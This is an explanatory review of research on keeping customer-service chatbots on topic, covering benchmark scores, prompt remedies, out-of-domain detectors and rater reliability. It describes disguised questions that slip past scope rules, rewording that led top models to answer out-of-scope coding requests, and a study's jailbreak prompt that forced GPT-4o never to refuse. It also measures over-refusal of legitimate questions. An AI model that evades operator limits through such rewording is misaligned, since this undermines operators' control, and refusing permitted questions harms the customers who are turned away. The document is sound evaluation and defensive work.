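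Companies have had trouble keeping assistants to one subject. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports that the restaurant chain's assistant answered coding questions until Chipotle fixed it. McLaughlin and Holmes, in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild*, report that someone got a shopping chatbot on Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany, and that its supplier, Sierra, apologised to Gap. CX Foundation considers the Chipotle case a minor embarrassment at most, but thinks such failures become serious when they involve prices, refunds, personal data or regulated advice.

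*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep to a declared scope. Five open-weight models could correctly answer 81% to 85% of the test's off-topic questions. If these models abstained exactly when they would be wrong, they would refuse only 15% to 19% of those questions, although the operator wants them to refuse them all.

### A test with 21 assistants

Lei and colleagues wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a banking helper, a travel booking assistant and a companion for patients preparing for medical visits. Each prompt describes the assistant's role and lists what it may and may not do. It also gives rules for resisting manipulation, a fixed reply to out-of-scope questions and some sample exchanges. The researchers put three kinds of question to each assistant:

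- **In-scope questions.** GPT-5 wrote 50 for each assistant. Three annotators read the assistant's rules and judged whether each question was in scope, and the final set contains only questions on which all three agreed.
- **Plainly off-topic questions.** Every assistant received the same 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school, university and professional subjects.
- **Disguised questions.** A language model reworded every off-topic question for each assistant so that it looked on-topic but still had the same answer. This produced 70,371 questions in English.

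The off-topic labels are imperfect because a small model checked each MMLU question for relevance to only one randomly chosen assistant. A nutrition question that passed this check could be less clearly off-topic for the patients' companion. The in-scope questions are also multiple choice, a format that real customers rarely use.

The score combines A, the percentage of in-scope questions that the assistant accepts, with R, the average of its refusal rates on plain and disguised questions:

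score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

This is the harmonic mean, as in F1, so an assistant that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that answers everything. Qwen-3 with 235 billion parameters accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of the plain off-topic ones and 28.70% of the disguised ones:

- R = (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01
- score = 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77

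### How the models scored

The table gives results in English for ten of the models.

| Model | In-scope accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14% | 99.91% | 76.44% | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 98.86% | 37.32% | 79.90 |
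| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.05% | 99.32% | 28.70% | 77.77 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 92.68% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.90% | 7.90% | 77.96% | 60.05 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 69.73% | 4.21% | 53.93 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

Models with similar scores can behave very differently. Mistral scored slightly higher than Qwen-3, but it would turn away more than a quarter of customers with legitimate questions, while Qwen-3 would turn away about one in a hundred. Qwen-3's weakness is disguised questions, which make up half of R. Ordinary customers have little reason to disguise a question, so many operators would be better off with Qwen-3. If R included only the plain questions, Qwen-3 would score 99.2, GPT-5 98.7, Claude Opus 4.1 97.4 and Mistral 84.5.

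Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most plain off-topic questions but refused most disguised ones, possibly because the disguised versions looked like the manipulation attempts that the system prompts warned against. Models with high scores can still fail to stay on topic. Lei and colleagues show both GPT-5 and Claude Opus answering an out-of-scope coding question after a further change to its wording.

Of the seven Qwen-3 model sizes tested with and without reasoning, five were worse at keeping to their scope with it. The 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.61 to 34.17. But the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 50.92 to 78.74 and the 30-billion-parameter model from 65.10 to 88.64. For those two sizes, the test compared separately released reasoning and ordinary models, whereas each of the other five was a single model run in two modes. Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads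 models to justify accepting disguised questions. Judging by the two exceptions, this effect may depend on how developers train the model.

Results also varied with language. The large Qwen-3 model refused 28.70% of disguised questions in English, 39.62% in Chinese and 61.57% in Hindi. The researchers translated the disguised English questions into Chinese and Hindi, which may have weakened the disguise. Some of the printed scores for these languages are wrong. For example, the paper lists a score of 13.90 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model in Chinese, but the formula gives 38.9.

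These models date from 2025 or earlier. The nearest result for 2026 models comes from *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect limits on their actions while they pursue a goal. It does not test which subjects they discuss. Across eight models, the share of runs that stayed within the limits ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. These figures are probably somewhat low, because the judge wrongly counted some runs as violations. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on task capability, but 35.6 points higher on staying within the limits.

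### What the system prompt changes

Lei and colleagues divided each system prompt into eight parts and added them one at a time. With only the opening part, Llama 3.3 refused 18.38% of plain off-topic questions. With four parts it refused 32.55%, with five 73.45% and with six 84.64%. In the published banking and travel prompts, the fifth part contains the rules for resisting manipulation and the sixth contains the fixed reply to out-of-scope questions. A list of forbidden subjects therefore seems to increase refusals less than a clear instruction on how to refuse. Adding the last two parts, sample exchanges and a summary, lowered the rate to 70.69%.

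Llama accepted more than 96% of in-scope questions however many parts the prompt had. Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 90.57% with one part to 71.73% with all eight, so a longer prompt can also make an assistant reject more questions it should answer.

An assistant that has answered one off-topic question may be more likely to answer another. As a human resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.60% of plain off-topic questions when they came first in a conversation, but only 52.99% when they came right after a disguised question it had answered. Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters showed no such drop on plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 74.16% to 23.28%.

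### Two reminders after the question

Lei and colleagues also tried adding a short instruction after the user's question. One version instructs the model to restate the question in its shortest form, which should remove any disguise. The other instructs it to return to its system prompt and forget the text above. The table shows how each affected in-scope acceptance and the overall score in English, with the scores recalculated from their components.

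| Model | Accepted: no reminder | Accepted: restate | Accepted: point back | Score: no reminder | Score: restate | Score: point back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.62% | 91.43% | 98.29% | 53.9 | 77.2 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 84.57% | 88.57% | 86.19% | 65.1 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.14% | 90.76% | 84.38% | 70.3 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.14% | 76.26% | 79.65% | 80.0 | 84.5 | 88.5 |
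| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.71% | 92.66% | 37.14% | 63.8 | 57.4 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.40% | 98.19% | 89.0 | 92.2 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.67% | 81.93% | 56.57% | 79.9 | 83.6 | 71.4 |

A reminder pointing Llama 3.3 back to its instructions raised its score from 53.93 to 94.99. The model refused 85.43% of disguised questions, up from 4.21%, while its in-scope acceptance fell by little more than one point. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than four in ten legitimate questions. The paper's text credits the reminder with improving Flash-Lite's score, but its table shows that the improvement came from restating the question. The effect also depends on language. In Chinese, the reminder cut Mistral's in-scope acceptance from 75.43% to 30.48%.

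Both reminders also tell the model to decide whether to respond and to begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". Some of the gain may come from this explicit decision, but the tables include no test of the decision alone.

Operators who can read a model's raw token scores have another option. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, compute the scores for each next token twice, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a generic one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then exaggerate the difference:

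adjusted score = z_sys + α (z_sys − z_def)

Here z_sys is a token's score with the operator's prompt, z_def is its score with the generic prompt, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose "Sorry" scores 2 with the operator's prompt and 0 with the generic one, while "Iron" scores 3 and 3.5. Without the adjustment, the model would most likely begin with "Iron" and answer the question. With α = 1, "Sorry" rises to 4 and "Iron" falls to 2.5, so a refusal becomes more likely.

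Dong and colleagues tested this on a sample of the *OffTopicEval* questions with five open-weight models. With α = 1, Llama 3.1 8B refused 60.63% of plain off-topic questions, up from 17.93%, and its overall score rose from 17.58 to 49.87. But it accepted 72.54% of in-scope questions, down from 98.89%. In-scope acceptance fell for all five models in the paper's table, although the paper describes it as stable or rising. The overall score rose for four of the five.

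Fine-tuning was the least successful remedy. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope examples from ten assistants. After training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model went from refusing 59.57% of plain off-topic questions to refusing 2.91%. The in-scope examples used answers that the model had written without a system prompt, so the training may have taught it to ignore the prompt.

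### Questions that the documents seem to cover

A question can resemble an entry in the knowledge base that doesn't answer it, like the one about fever after a flu vaccine. Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, built a large set of such questions from 2,000 news articles published between January and September 2024. For each article, they used a language model to:

1. list the main claims in the article;
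2. hide a third of the claims at a time and guess them without seeing the article, over several rounds;
3. discard any guesses that the article supports;
4. turn each remaining guess into a question, and discard any question that the article answers.

One article reports on injuries to American football players, including Justin Jefferson of the Minnesota Vikings. The resulting question is how Jefferson's catching ability influenced the team's decision to draft him in 2020, which the article doesn't discuss.

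The method produced about 10,200 such questions and about 9,050 that the articles do answer. When people checked 216 of them, the automatic label was right for 94.9%. Peng and colleagues then gave six models an article and an unanswerable question, and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the reply pointed out that the article had no answer. This judge was right on 98.2% of 113 replies that people had also labelled. The table shows how often three of the models pointed out that the article had no answer.

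| Model | Plain prompt | Two examples added | Told to reason and to say if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the gains in the last column to step-by-step reasoning. But the step-by-step prompt also told the model to state explicitly when the document could not answer the question, and the plain prompt did not. That instruction may account for much of the improvement. The table covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't show whether these prompts made the models reject more answerable ones.

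Similarity to the knowledge base is a poor way to detect these questions. Peng and colleagues searched all 2,000 articles for each unanswerable question, using five search methods. The misleading source article ranked first for 46% to 56% of the questions and in the top ten for 75% to 85%. A detector that accepts any question close to a stored document would therefore accept many unanswerable ones.

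A detector has to read the question and the document together. For all three models tested, a small classifier using the internal vectors the model produced after processing both was more accurate than asking the model directly. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the classifier was about as accurate as asking the 70-billion-parameter one. Like the P(IK) results, this suggests that a model's vectors can indicate a problem that its written reply doesn't mention.

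### Detectors built from the knowledge base

A much simpler program may be enough to detect questions on another subject altogether. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues built detectors that decide, before a language model sees a question, whether the knowledge base can support an answer. They start with embeddings of 768 numbers and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the knowledge base's entries vary most. They keep a few of these directions, either those with the most variation or those that best separate sample questions within the knowledge base's subject from sample questions outside it. A question's position along these directions describes it in far fewer numbers.

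One detector draws a ball around the new question in this smaller space and checks which training questions fall inside. If the ball contains four vaccine questions and one tax question, the detector accepts the new question. If the ball contains mostly off-topic questions, or is empty, the detector flags it. The researchers also tried standard classifiers and several existing methods, including Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours.

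They tested these methods in 16 domains, using questions from the other domains as the outside examples for each. For the COVID-19 knowledge base, they added hostile queries written by GPT-4o and 201 hand-labelled queries from the 4chan attack on VIRA. The table shows the share of questions that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Numbers per question | Other domains | Generated hostile queries | Real 4chan queries |
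|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | about 13 | 98.5% | 93.7% | 76.1% |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | about 136 | 97.6% | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 99.0% | 94.4% | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 768 | 97.6% | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| ODIN, based on classifier confidence | 768 | 96.6% | 84.9% | 35.3% |

The detectors were almost perfectly accurate on other domains but much less accurate on the real hostile queries. Three methods had exactly the same accuracy on those queries, 76.6%, and even that may overstate how well they separated queries inside the domain from those outside it. All three would get this score if they flagged almost every query and about three-quarters of the sample was outside the domain. One of the three flags any query that has no familiar question nearby, and on a larger set of 4chan queries it found one for only 0.7%, so it flagged nearly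 all of them.

The result also depends on the outside examples used in training. When the ball detector learned from questions in other domains, its accuracy on the generated hostile queries was only 53.3%. However, some of those queries may be mislabeled. One is about whether COVID vaccines install microchips, a question that a good vaccine knowledge base should answer.

### A small detector against GPT-4o

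Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared one of their detectors, a Gaussian mixture model, with GPT-4o prompted to classify questions as inside or outside the domain. The mixture model describes each class of questions as a blend of bell curves. The researchers tested both on 150 reworded vaccine questions and 150 queries from the 4chan attack.

| | Small detector | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
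| Vaccine questions accepted | 134 of 150 | 126 of 150 |
| 4chan queries flagged | 48 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Right in total | 182 of 300 | 215 of 300 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

The detector was more than 100,000 times faster than GPT-4o, but it missed two-thirds of the hostile queries. Its time excludes computing the embedding, which a retrieval system needs for its search anyway. GPT-4o flagged nearly twice as many hostile queries, but it also rejected more vaccine questions and needs a paid call for every message. Both may have done better than these figures suggest, because all 150 hostile queries were counted as outside the domain, even though the knowledge base could answer some queries from that attack.

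### When a separate gate is worth adding

A gate is most useful when the off-topic questions are plain and the model itself rarely refuses them. Llama 3.1 8B answered three-quarters of the plain off-topic questions in *OffTopicEval*, so a gate that recognises other subjects could stop many unwanted answers. Claude Opus 4.1 already refused 95% of them, so a gate would stop few additional answers and would add false alarms.

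When outside questions are rare, these false alarms can far outnumber the correct flags. Given 9,800 vaccine questions and 200 hostile ones, at the rates in the comparison above, the small detector would flag 64 of the hostile questions and 1,045 of the vaccine questions. GPT-4o would flag about 119 and 1,568. Neither result is acceptable if the assistant refuses every flagged question instead of offering a menu like VIRA's. An operator could raise the threshold until the detector flagged very few vaccine questions, but it would then catch even fewer hostile ones.

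A gate based on embeddings doesn't follow instructions, so a user can't tell it to ignore its rules, but rewording a question can still cause errors. Lei and colleagues plotted the embeddings of their questions and found that the disguised ones had moved closer to the in-scope ones, though the two groups didn't fully overlap. If the gate judges each message separately, an earlier mistake doesn't affect later decisions, whereas it did with Llama 3.3. But such a gate may flag a follow-up like "And for children?", which makes sense only with the previous message.

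The language model is better suited to handle questions that a document only seems to cover, with a clear instruction to say when the document has no answer. An operator can use both the gate and this instruction, since the gate adds almost no delay and the model has to read the retrieved entries anyway.

A false alarm does less harm when the system can send the question elsewhere. Shaheen and Mendelson designed their detector partly for services that run several specialised assistants, where a request outside one assistant's scope can go to another.

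## Human ratings of answers to out-of-domain questions

An assistant that strays from its subject may still answer well. To find out how much worse its answers become outside the domain, researchers compare answer quality on the two kinds of question. The difference is the robustness gap:

gap = average quality on inside questions − average quality on outside questions

When every question has a known answer, quality can be measured as accuracy. The BERT model that Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned on SQuAD had an accuracy gap of 33 to 63 percentage points between SQuAD and outside datasets, depending on the dataset. Free-text answers, such as an explanation of vaccine side effects, have no answer key, so researchers usually ask people to rate each answer, often from 1 to 5, and use the average rating to measure quality.

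Suppose raters give a chatbot an average of 4.6 on vaccine questions and 4.1 on questions about other subjects. The drop of 0.5 measures a loss of robustness only if five things are true:

- The outside questions are no harder than the inside ones for someone who knows both subjects.
- The raters judge both sets of answers equally well.
- A given rating means the same thing in both sets.
- The questions labelled "outside" really are outside.
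- The raters have a sensible rule for replies that decline to answer.

If any of these fails, ratings can drop even though the model is equally good in both domains, or a real loss in quality can go unnoticed.

### Summaries from four sources

Ren and colleagues collected human ratings for their model that summarises BBC news, using 100 summaries from each of four sources. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median. The table shows the average ratings on the original scale alongside ROUGE-1, an automatic score that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

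| Source of the text | Average human rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| BBC (inside) | 3.49 | 0.474 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | 3.12 | 0.226 |
| Reddit stories | 2.25 | 0.140 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.88 | 0.210 |

The gap in human ratings is 0.37 points for CNN and the Daily Mail and 1.61 for chat dialogues. ROUGE-1 falls by more than half between the BBC and CNN articles, while the human rating falls by only 11%. Unlike the human ratings, ROUGE-1 also ranks the chat summaries above the Reddit ones.

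Each collection has its own style of reference summary. BBC references are typically one sentence long, while CNN and Daily Mail references have several. A model that has learned to write one sentence will miss many words of a longer reference, however good its sentence is. The automatic score therefore partly measures whether the reference follows the BBC style, so Ren and colleagues relied mainly on the human ratings.

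Those ratings satisfy some of the five conditions better than others. Raters could judge all four sources reasonably well because they had the full document and could check the summary against it. It is less clear that a given rating always meant the same thing, because the instructions asked workers to consider informativeness, faithfulness to the document and fluency, then give a single number. Workers could give a 3 to a fluent summary with an invented detail or to an accurate one in clumsy English, and the mix of these cases may differ between news and chat.

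The sources may also differ in difficulty. A rambling conversation among friends is probably harder to summarise in a sentence than a news report, even for someone used to both. Because the workers rated only one model's summaries, the ratings can't separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of difficult text.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well perplexity predicted the ratings within each source. The rank correlation was 0.256 for BBC articles, 0.186 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.081 for Reddit stories and 0.068 for chat dialogues. With 100 summaries per source, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the correlation for dialogues could be zero, and the difference between BBC articles and dialogues is only just large enough to rule out chance.

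The Mahalanobis distance of a chat summary's embedding had a correlation of 0.352 with the workers' ratings of the summary. No score could have predicted the ratings if the workers had rated carelessly, so the ratings contained information about quality that perplexity did not measure.

### Answers from a vaccine chatbot

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the gap for a chatbot in which GPT-4o answers using retrieved vaccine entries. The inside set was 150 reworded vaccine questions and the outside set was 150 messages from the 4chan attack, the same questions they used to compare the small detector with GPT-4o. Ten annotators, some of them volunteers, rated the answers from 1 to 5 for relevance and for correctness, with two annotators per answer. A smaller study used 75 inside and 75 outside questions about substance use, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers.

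In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were really equal. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

| Subject and measure | Inside | Outside | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 | 0.00004 |
| Vaccines, correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 | 0.571 |
| Substance use, relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 | 0.001 |
| Substance use, correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 | 0.064 |

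Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that out-of-domain questions mainly make the answers less relevant, though they often remain factually correct. This is plausible, but "correctness" has a narrow meaning here. The researchers also had GPT-4o judge the answers, and its instructions for rating correctness included the answer but not the question, so a true paragraph about the price of a vaccine dose would count as a fully correct reply to the question about the signing bonus. A high score therefore shows only that the chatbot seldom stated falsehoods.

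The inside questions were also about as easy for this chatbot as they could be, since each was a rewording of a question from its own subject data. The outside messages came from people trying to provoke the chatbot, so they differed from the inside questions in tone and purpose as well as subject. The relevance gap of 0.34 therefore can't be attributed to subject alone.

Having people answer the same questions would help separate these effects. Suppose doctors answer both sets, and raters give their answers 4.7 on the in-domain set and 4.5 on the out-of-domain set, while the chatbot gets 4.6 and 4.1. The doctors' drop of 0.2 estimates how much harder the out-of-domain questions are, which leaves 0.3 of the chatbot's 0.5 drop as its loss of robustness. This works only if the doctors know both subjects equally well. Measuring the gap with the same precision also requires about twice as many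 answers in each of the four groups, unless people and chatbots tend to do well on the same questions.

### When "outside" questions have answers in the knowledge base

The vaccine knowledge base could answer some of the 4chan messages, but Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues treated all 150 in the rating study as outside.

Such errors usually hide part of the gap. If a share m of the "outside" questions is really inside, and the chatbot answers those as well as other inside questions, then

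observed gap = (1 − m) × true gap

For example, if a quarter of the 150 messages were answerable, the relevance gap of 0.34 would correspond to a true gap of about 0.45.

The ratings partly support this explanation. Human raters gave the answers an average relevance of 4.04 for the 48 messages that the small detector flagged and 4.54 for the 102 that it accepted. The second figure is much closer to the inside average. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret this to mean that the detector's mistakes are fairly harmless. But some of the 102 may not have been mistakes, because the knowledge base may have covered them. Hand labels for all 150 messages would show which were mistakes.

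### How many answers it takes to find a small gap

The correctness result for vaccines could easily be mistaken for evidence that there is no gap. The number of answers needed in each group to detect a difference δ is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The correctness ratings had standard deviations of 0.67 inside and 0.75 outside, so 0.7 is a reasonable value for σ. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points then takes

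n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 770

independently rated answers per group. With 150 per group, a study has 80% power only for differences of about 0.23 or more.

The observed difference in correctness was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.21. The outside answers might therefore have been anywhere from slightly more correct than the inside ones to a fifth of a point less correct. A loss of a fifth of a point would be serious for a medical chatbot, because an average falls by that much if one answer in twenty drops from 5 to 1.

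Ratings of the same answer are not independent of each other, and neither are ratings by the same person. Each annotator supplied about 60 ratings of each kind on average, so one strict annotator could lower many scores. Annotators also gave the top score of 5 for relevance 73% of the time and for correctness 61% of the time, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one.

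The correctness gap in the substance-use study was 0.24, nearly five times as large as the one for vaccines. It also missed significance at the 5% level, but the study had half as many questions, so this result is weak evidence that correctness is the same inside and outside the domain. When the researchers had GPT-4o both write and judge the substance-use answers, average correctness fell from 4.84 inside the domain to 4.41 outside it (p = 0.002). The finding that correctness holds up outside the domain therefore does not apply generally, even within this paper.

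### How to rate a refusal

A reply such as "I can't help with that" contains no false statement but doesn't answer the question, so raters could reasonably give it a 5 for correctness, a 1, or no rating.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues avoided most such cases by using a jailbreak prompt that told GPT-4o to play a character that never refuses. This produced answers to 281 of the 300 questions, and repeated attempts with another prompt produced 16 more. The ratings therefore apply to a chatbot forced to answer. In normal use, the same model would probably have declined some of the hostile messages.

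Leaving out the three remaining refusals raised the GPT-4o judge's average correctness score for the outside group from 4.47 to 4.54, which implies that the judge had given each refusal about 1 out of 5. The researchers also decided that science could not settle the correctness of 18 answers (6%). When those answers were included, average correctness dropped significantly, from 4.75 to 4.47. There was no significant drop once they were removed, with averages of 4.76 and 4.78. Which answers to leave out was also open to dispute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the judge instead, marked some answers "N/A" without being instructed to, and only 12 of those were also on the list the researchers had made separately.

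People tend to give refusals lower overall ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model responses and another group rate the same responses from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error, including a factual mistake. If raters think an out-of-domain question is reasonable, they may rate a chatbot lower for correctly declining to answer it.

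An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A chatbot that answers 100 outside questions would get an average of 4.5 on 60 of them and 2 on the other 40, or 3.5 overall. Its average on inside questions is 4.5, so the gap is 1.0. Now a detector makes it abstain on exactly the 40 bad answers:

| Rule for abstentions | Outside average | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each abstention 1 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
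| Rate each abstention 3 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Leave abstentions out | 4.5 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the detector appears to make the chatbot less robust, while under the last it appears to remove the problem entirely. Leaving abstentions out is the clearest choice if the study also reports how many there were, for example with a quality-abstention curve.

### What raters agree on and what they miss

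Researchers often check ratings by measuring how far raters agree. Cohen's kappa, which Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used with a small modification, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of items on which two raters agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because 61% of the correctness ratings were 5s, two annotators who picked ratings at random in the same proportions would agree about 44% of the time. A kappa of 0.20 then corresponds to agreement on about 55% of answers.

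The researchers had decided in advance to drop any annotator whose average kappa was below 0.20, which removed three of the ten for relevance and four for correctness. This made little difference to the results, as the average correctness rating had been 4.33 in both groups before the exclusions. Correctness was evidently hard for the annotators to judge, since four of the ten didn't reach even the low threshold of 0.20.

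Bai and colleagues found similarly weak agreement in the comparisons used to train Anthropic's early assistants. Crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on roughly 63% of about 320 pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers did not expect the crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links.

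Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they may all miss the same errors. In a study by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers agreed fairly well on whether a response contained a factual error, at 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers carefully checked a subset of responses themselves to see what the crowdworkers were missing. They had also given the model hidden instructions to sound either hesitant or authoritative. The table gives the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

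| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Telling the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google was not enough to prevent this. The researchers' percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 50 to 60 responses for each tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased their ratings. But the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the assertive responses that neither problem is likely to explain the whole difference.

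Tone can therefore distort a robustness gap in either direction. If a model with the error rates in the table sounded assertive on questions inside its domain and hesitant on those outside it, crowdworkers would report 4.9 percentage points more errors outside, while the researchers would report 12.1 points fewer. If a model sounds equally confident everywhere, raters may instead overlook the extra mistakes it makes on unfamiliar subjects. This second case is more worrying for the vaccine chatbot, because its reply about tax would be as fluent as its reply about side effects.

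Raters also have trouble judging one quality separately from another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual, yet crowdworkers marked them as containing more factual errors. When a chatbot's answers become less relevant outside its domain, ratings of their correctness may therefore fall even if the answers are just as accurate.

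### A comparison with professional writers

Bai and colleagues tried to compare their assistants with people. They hired writers with good records on the freelancing site Upwork, showed them some examples, and asked them to write conversations between a person and an ideal assistant. The researchers then removed the writers' final replies and had two models reply to the same prompts. One model was trained on ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other on ratings of helpfulness alone. Each model wrote 17 replies to each prompt, and the researchers used the one that an automatic scorer ranked in the middle so that they couldn't pick the best.

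Crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time and the purely helpful model 51% of the time. The researchers normally convert such percentages into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the model's lead in points. A win rate of 56% gives a lead of 42 points and one of 51% gives 7, so the first model should be about 35 points ahead of the second. This did not fit the ranking that the same kind of crowdworkers had produced in ordinary conversations with the models.

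Bai and colleagues suspected that the prompts were the cause, because the writers asked for different things than crowdworkers usually did. They left their ranking of the models unchanged and drew the writers' score as a wide band on their chart. Chance is another possible cause, since distinguishing 56% from 51% with 80% power takes about 1,560 comparisons per model. If the prompts were the cause, a preference measured on one set of prompts doesn't hold for another, even when the models are the same and the raters come from a similar pool.

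The prompts also limit what the comparison shows about people and models. Bai and colleagues describe many of them as "softball questions" that a model could easily answer, and doubt that anyone would need an assistant's help with some of the tasks. One prompt asked about the origin of the word "gaol", and the model's reply contained small errors that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They conclude that human feedback stops correcting a model once its errors become subtle enough. This probably happens with less subtle errors when the subject is unfamiliar, because raters know less about it.

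### Experts and fact-checking tools

Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, but mainly in their own fields. A vaccine specialist can judge the in-domain answers but may know no more about income tax than a crowdworker does. Because out-of-domain questions can cover any subject, a fair study would need several kinds of specialist. These specialists might use the rating scale differently, and a strict tax lawyer's low ratings could suggest a false difference in quality between in-domain and out-of-domain answers. One precaution is to have all the experts rate a few shared answers on general subjects and adjust for any who are consistently strict or lenient.

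Another remedy is to let a program look up the facts. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested this with LLM judges, which are language models that grade responses in place of people. For long factual answers, they had a model write two answers to each question, then added errors to one by hand so that they knew which was better. Their tool splits an answer into separate claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The judge then sees the search results and chooses between the answers.

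| Who chose the better answer | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked simply to pick the better answer | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, with the detailed ArenaHard instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Three people without special expertise | 77% | not tested |

The figure for people excludes the 18% of their verdicts that were ties. The tool greatly helped the judge with simple instructions, but better instructions alone produced most of the same gain. The benefit was much larger on difficult programming problems, where the tool could run the code. Judges without tools picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the incorrect programs and the judges preferred its style. The tool raised the accuracy of GPT-4o with the ArenaHard instructions from 38% to 72%. On hard school mathematics, accuracy with the tool was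 only about 56%, and the ArenaHard judge did better without it.

The system also has to recognise when its tools don't apply, which is a form of out-of-domain detection. Findeis and colleagues have a language model examine the responses first and use an ordinary judge if no tool seems useful. On general chat and safety tasks, for which they had not designed the tools, the system used the ordinary judge for 73.9% of items. On tasks within the tools' domain, it used the ordinary judge for at most 2.2%. Although the system used a tool on about a quarter of the outside items, its accuracy on the outside tasks fell by no more than about two points. In one type of mistake, it checked the facts in two replies when the right choice was the one that refused an unsafe request.

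Web search can't check everything, however. It would help with the signing bonus question if a tax authority had published the rule, but not with one about which vaccine a particular clinic gave someone. The tool also relies on a language model to interpret the pages it finds.

### LLM judges in specialist fields

A judge without tools can draw only on what it learned in training, so a subject can fall outside the judge's domain just as it can fall outside the chatbot's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could reproduce experts' labels in finance, law and biomedicine. The models labelled 200 multiple-choice items from each of five datasets, using the same written guidelines as the experts. With a plain prompt, four general-purpose models matched the experts on 64% to 69% of the items.

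Accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o matched the experts on 84.5% of the items in one legal dataset, CUAD, but only 44.5% in another, FoDS. Testing this judge only on CUAD would not have revealed its failures on FoDS. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly lowered their average accuracy, and two models built for reasoning mostly showed no statistically significant improvement.

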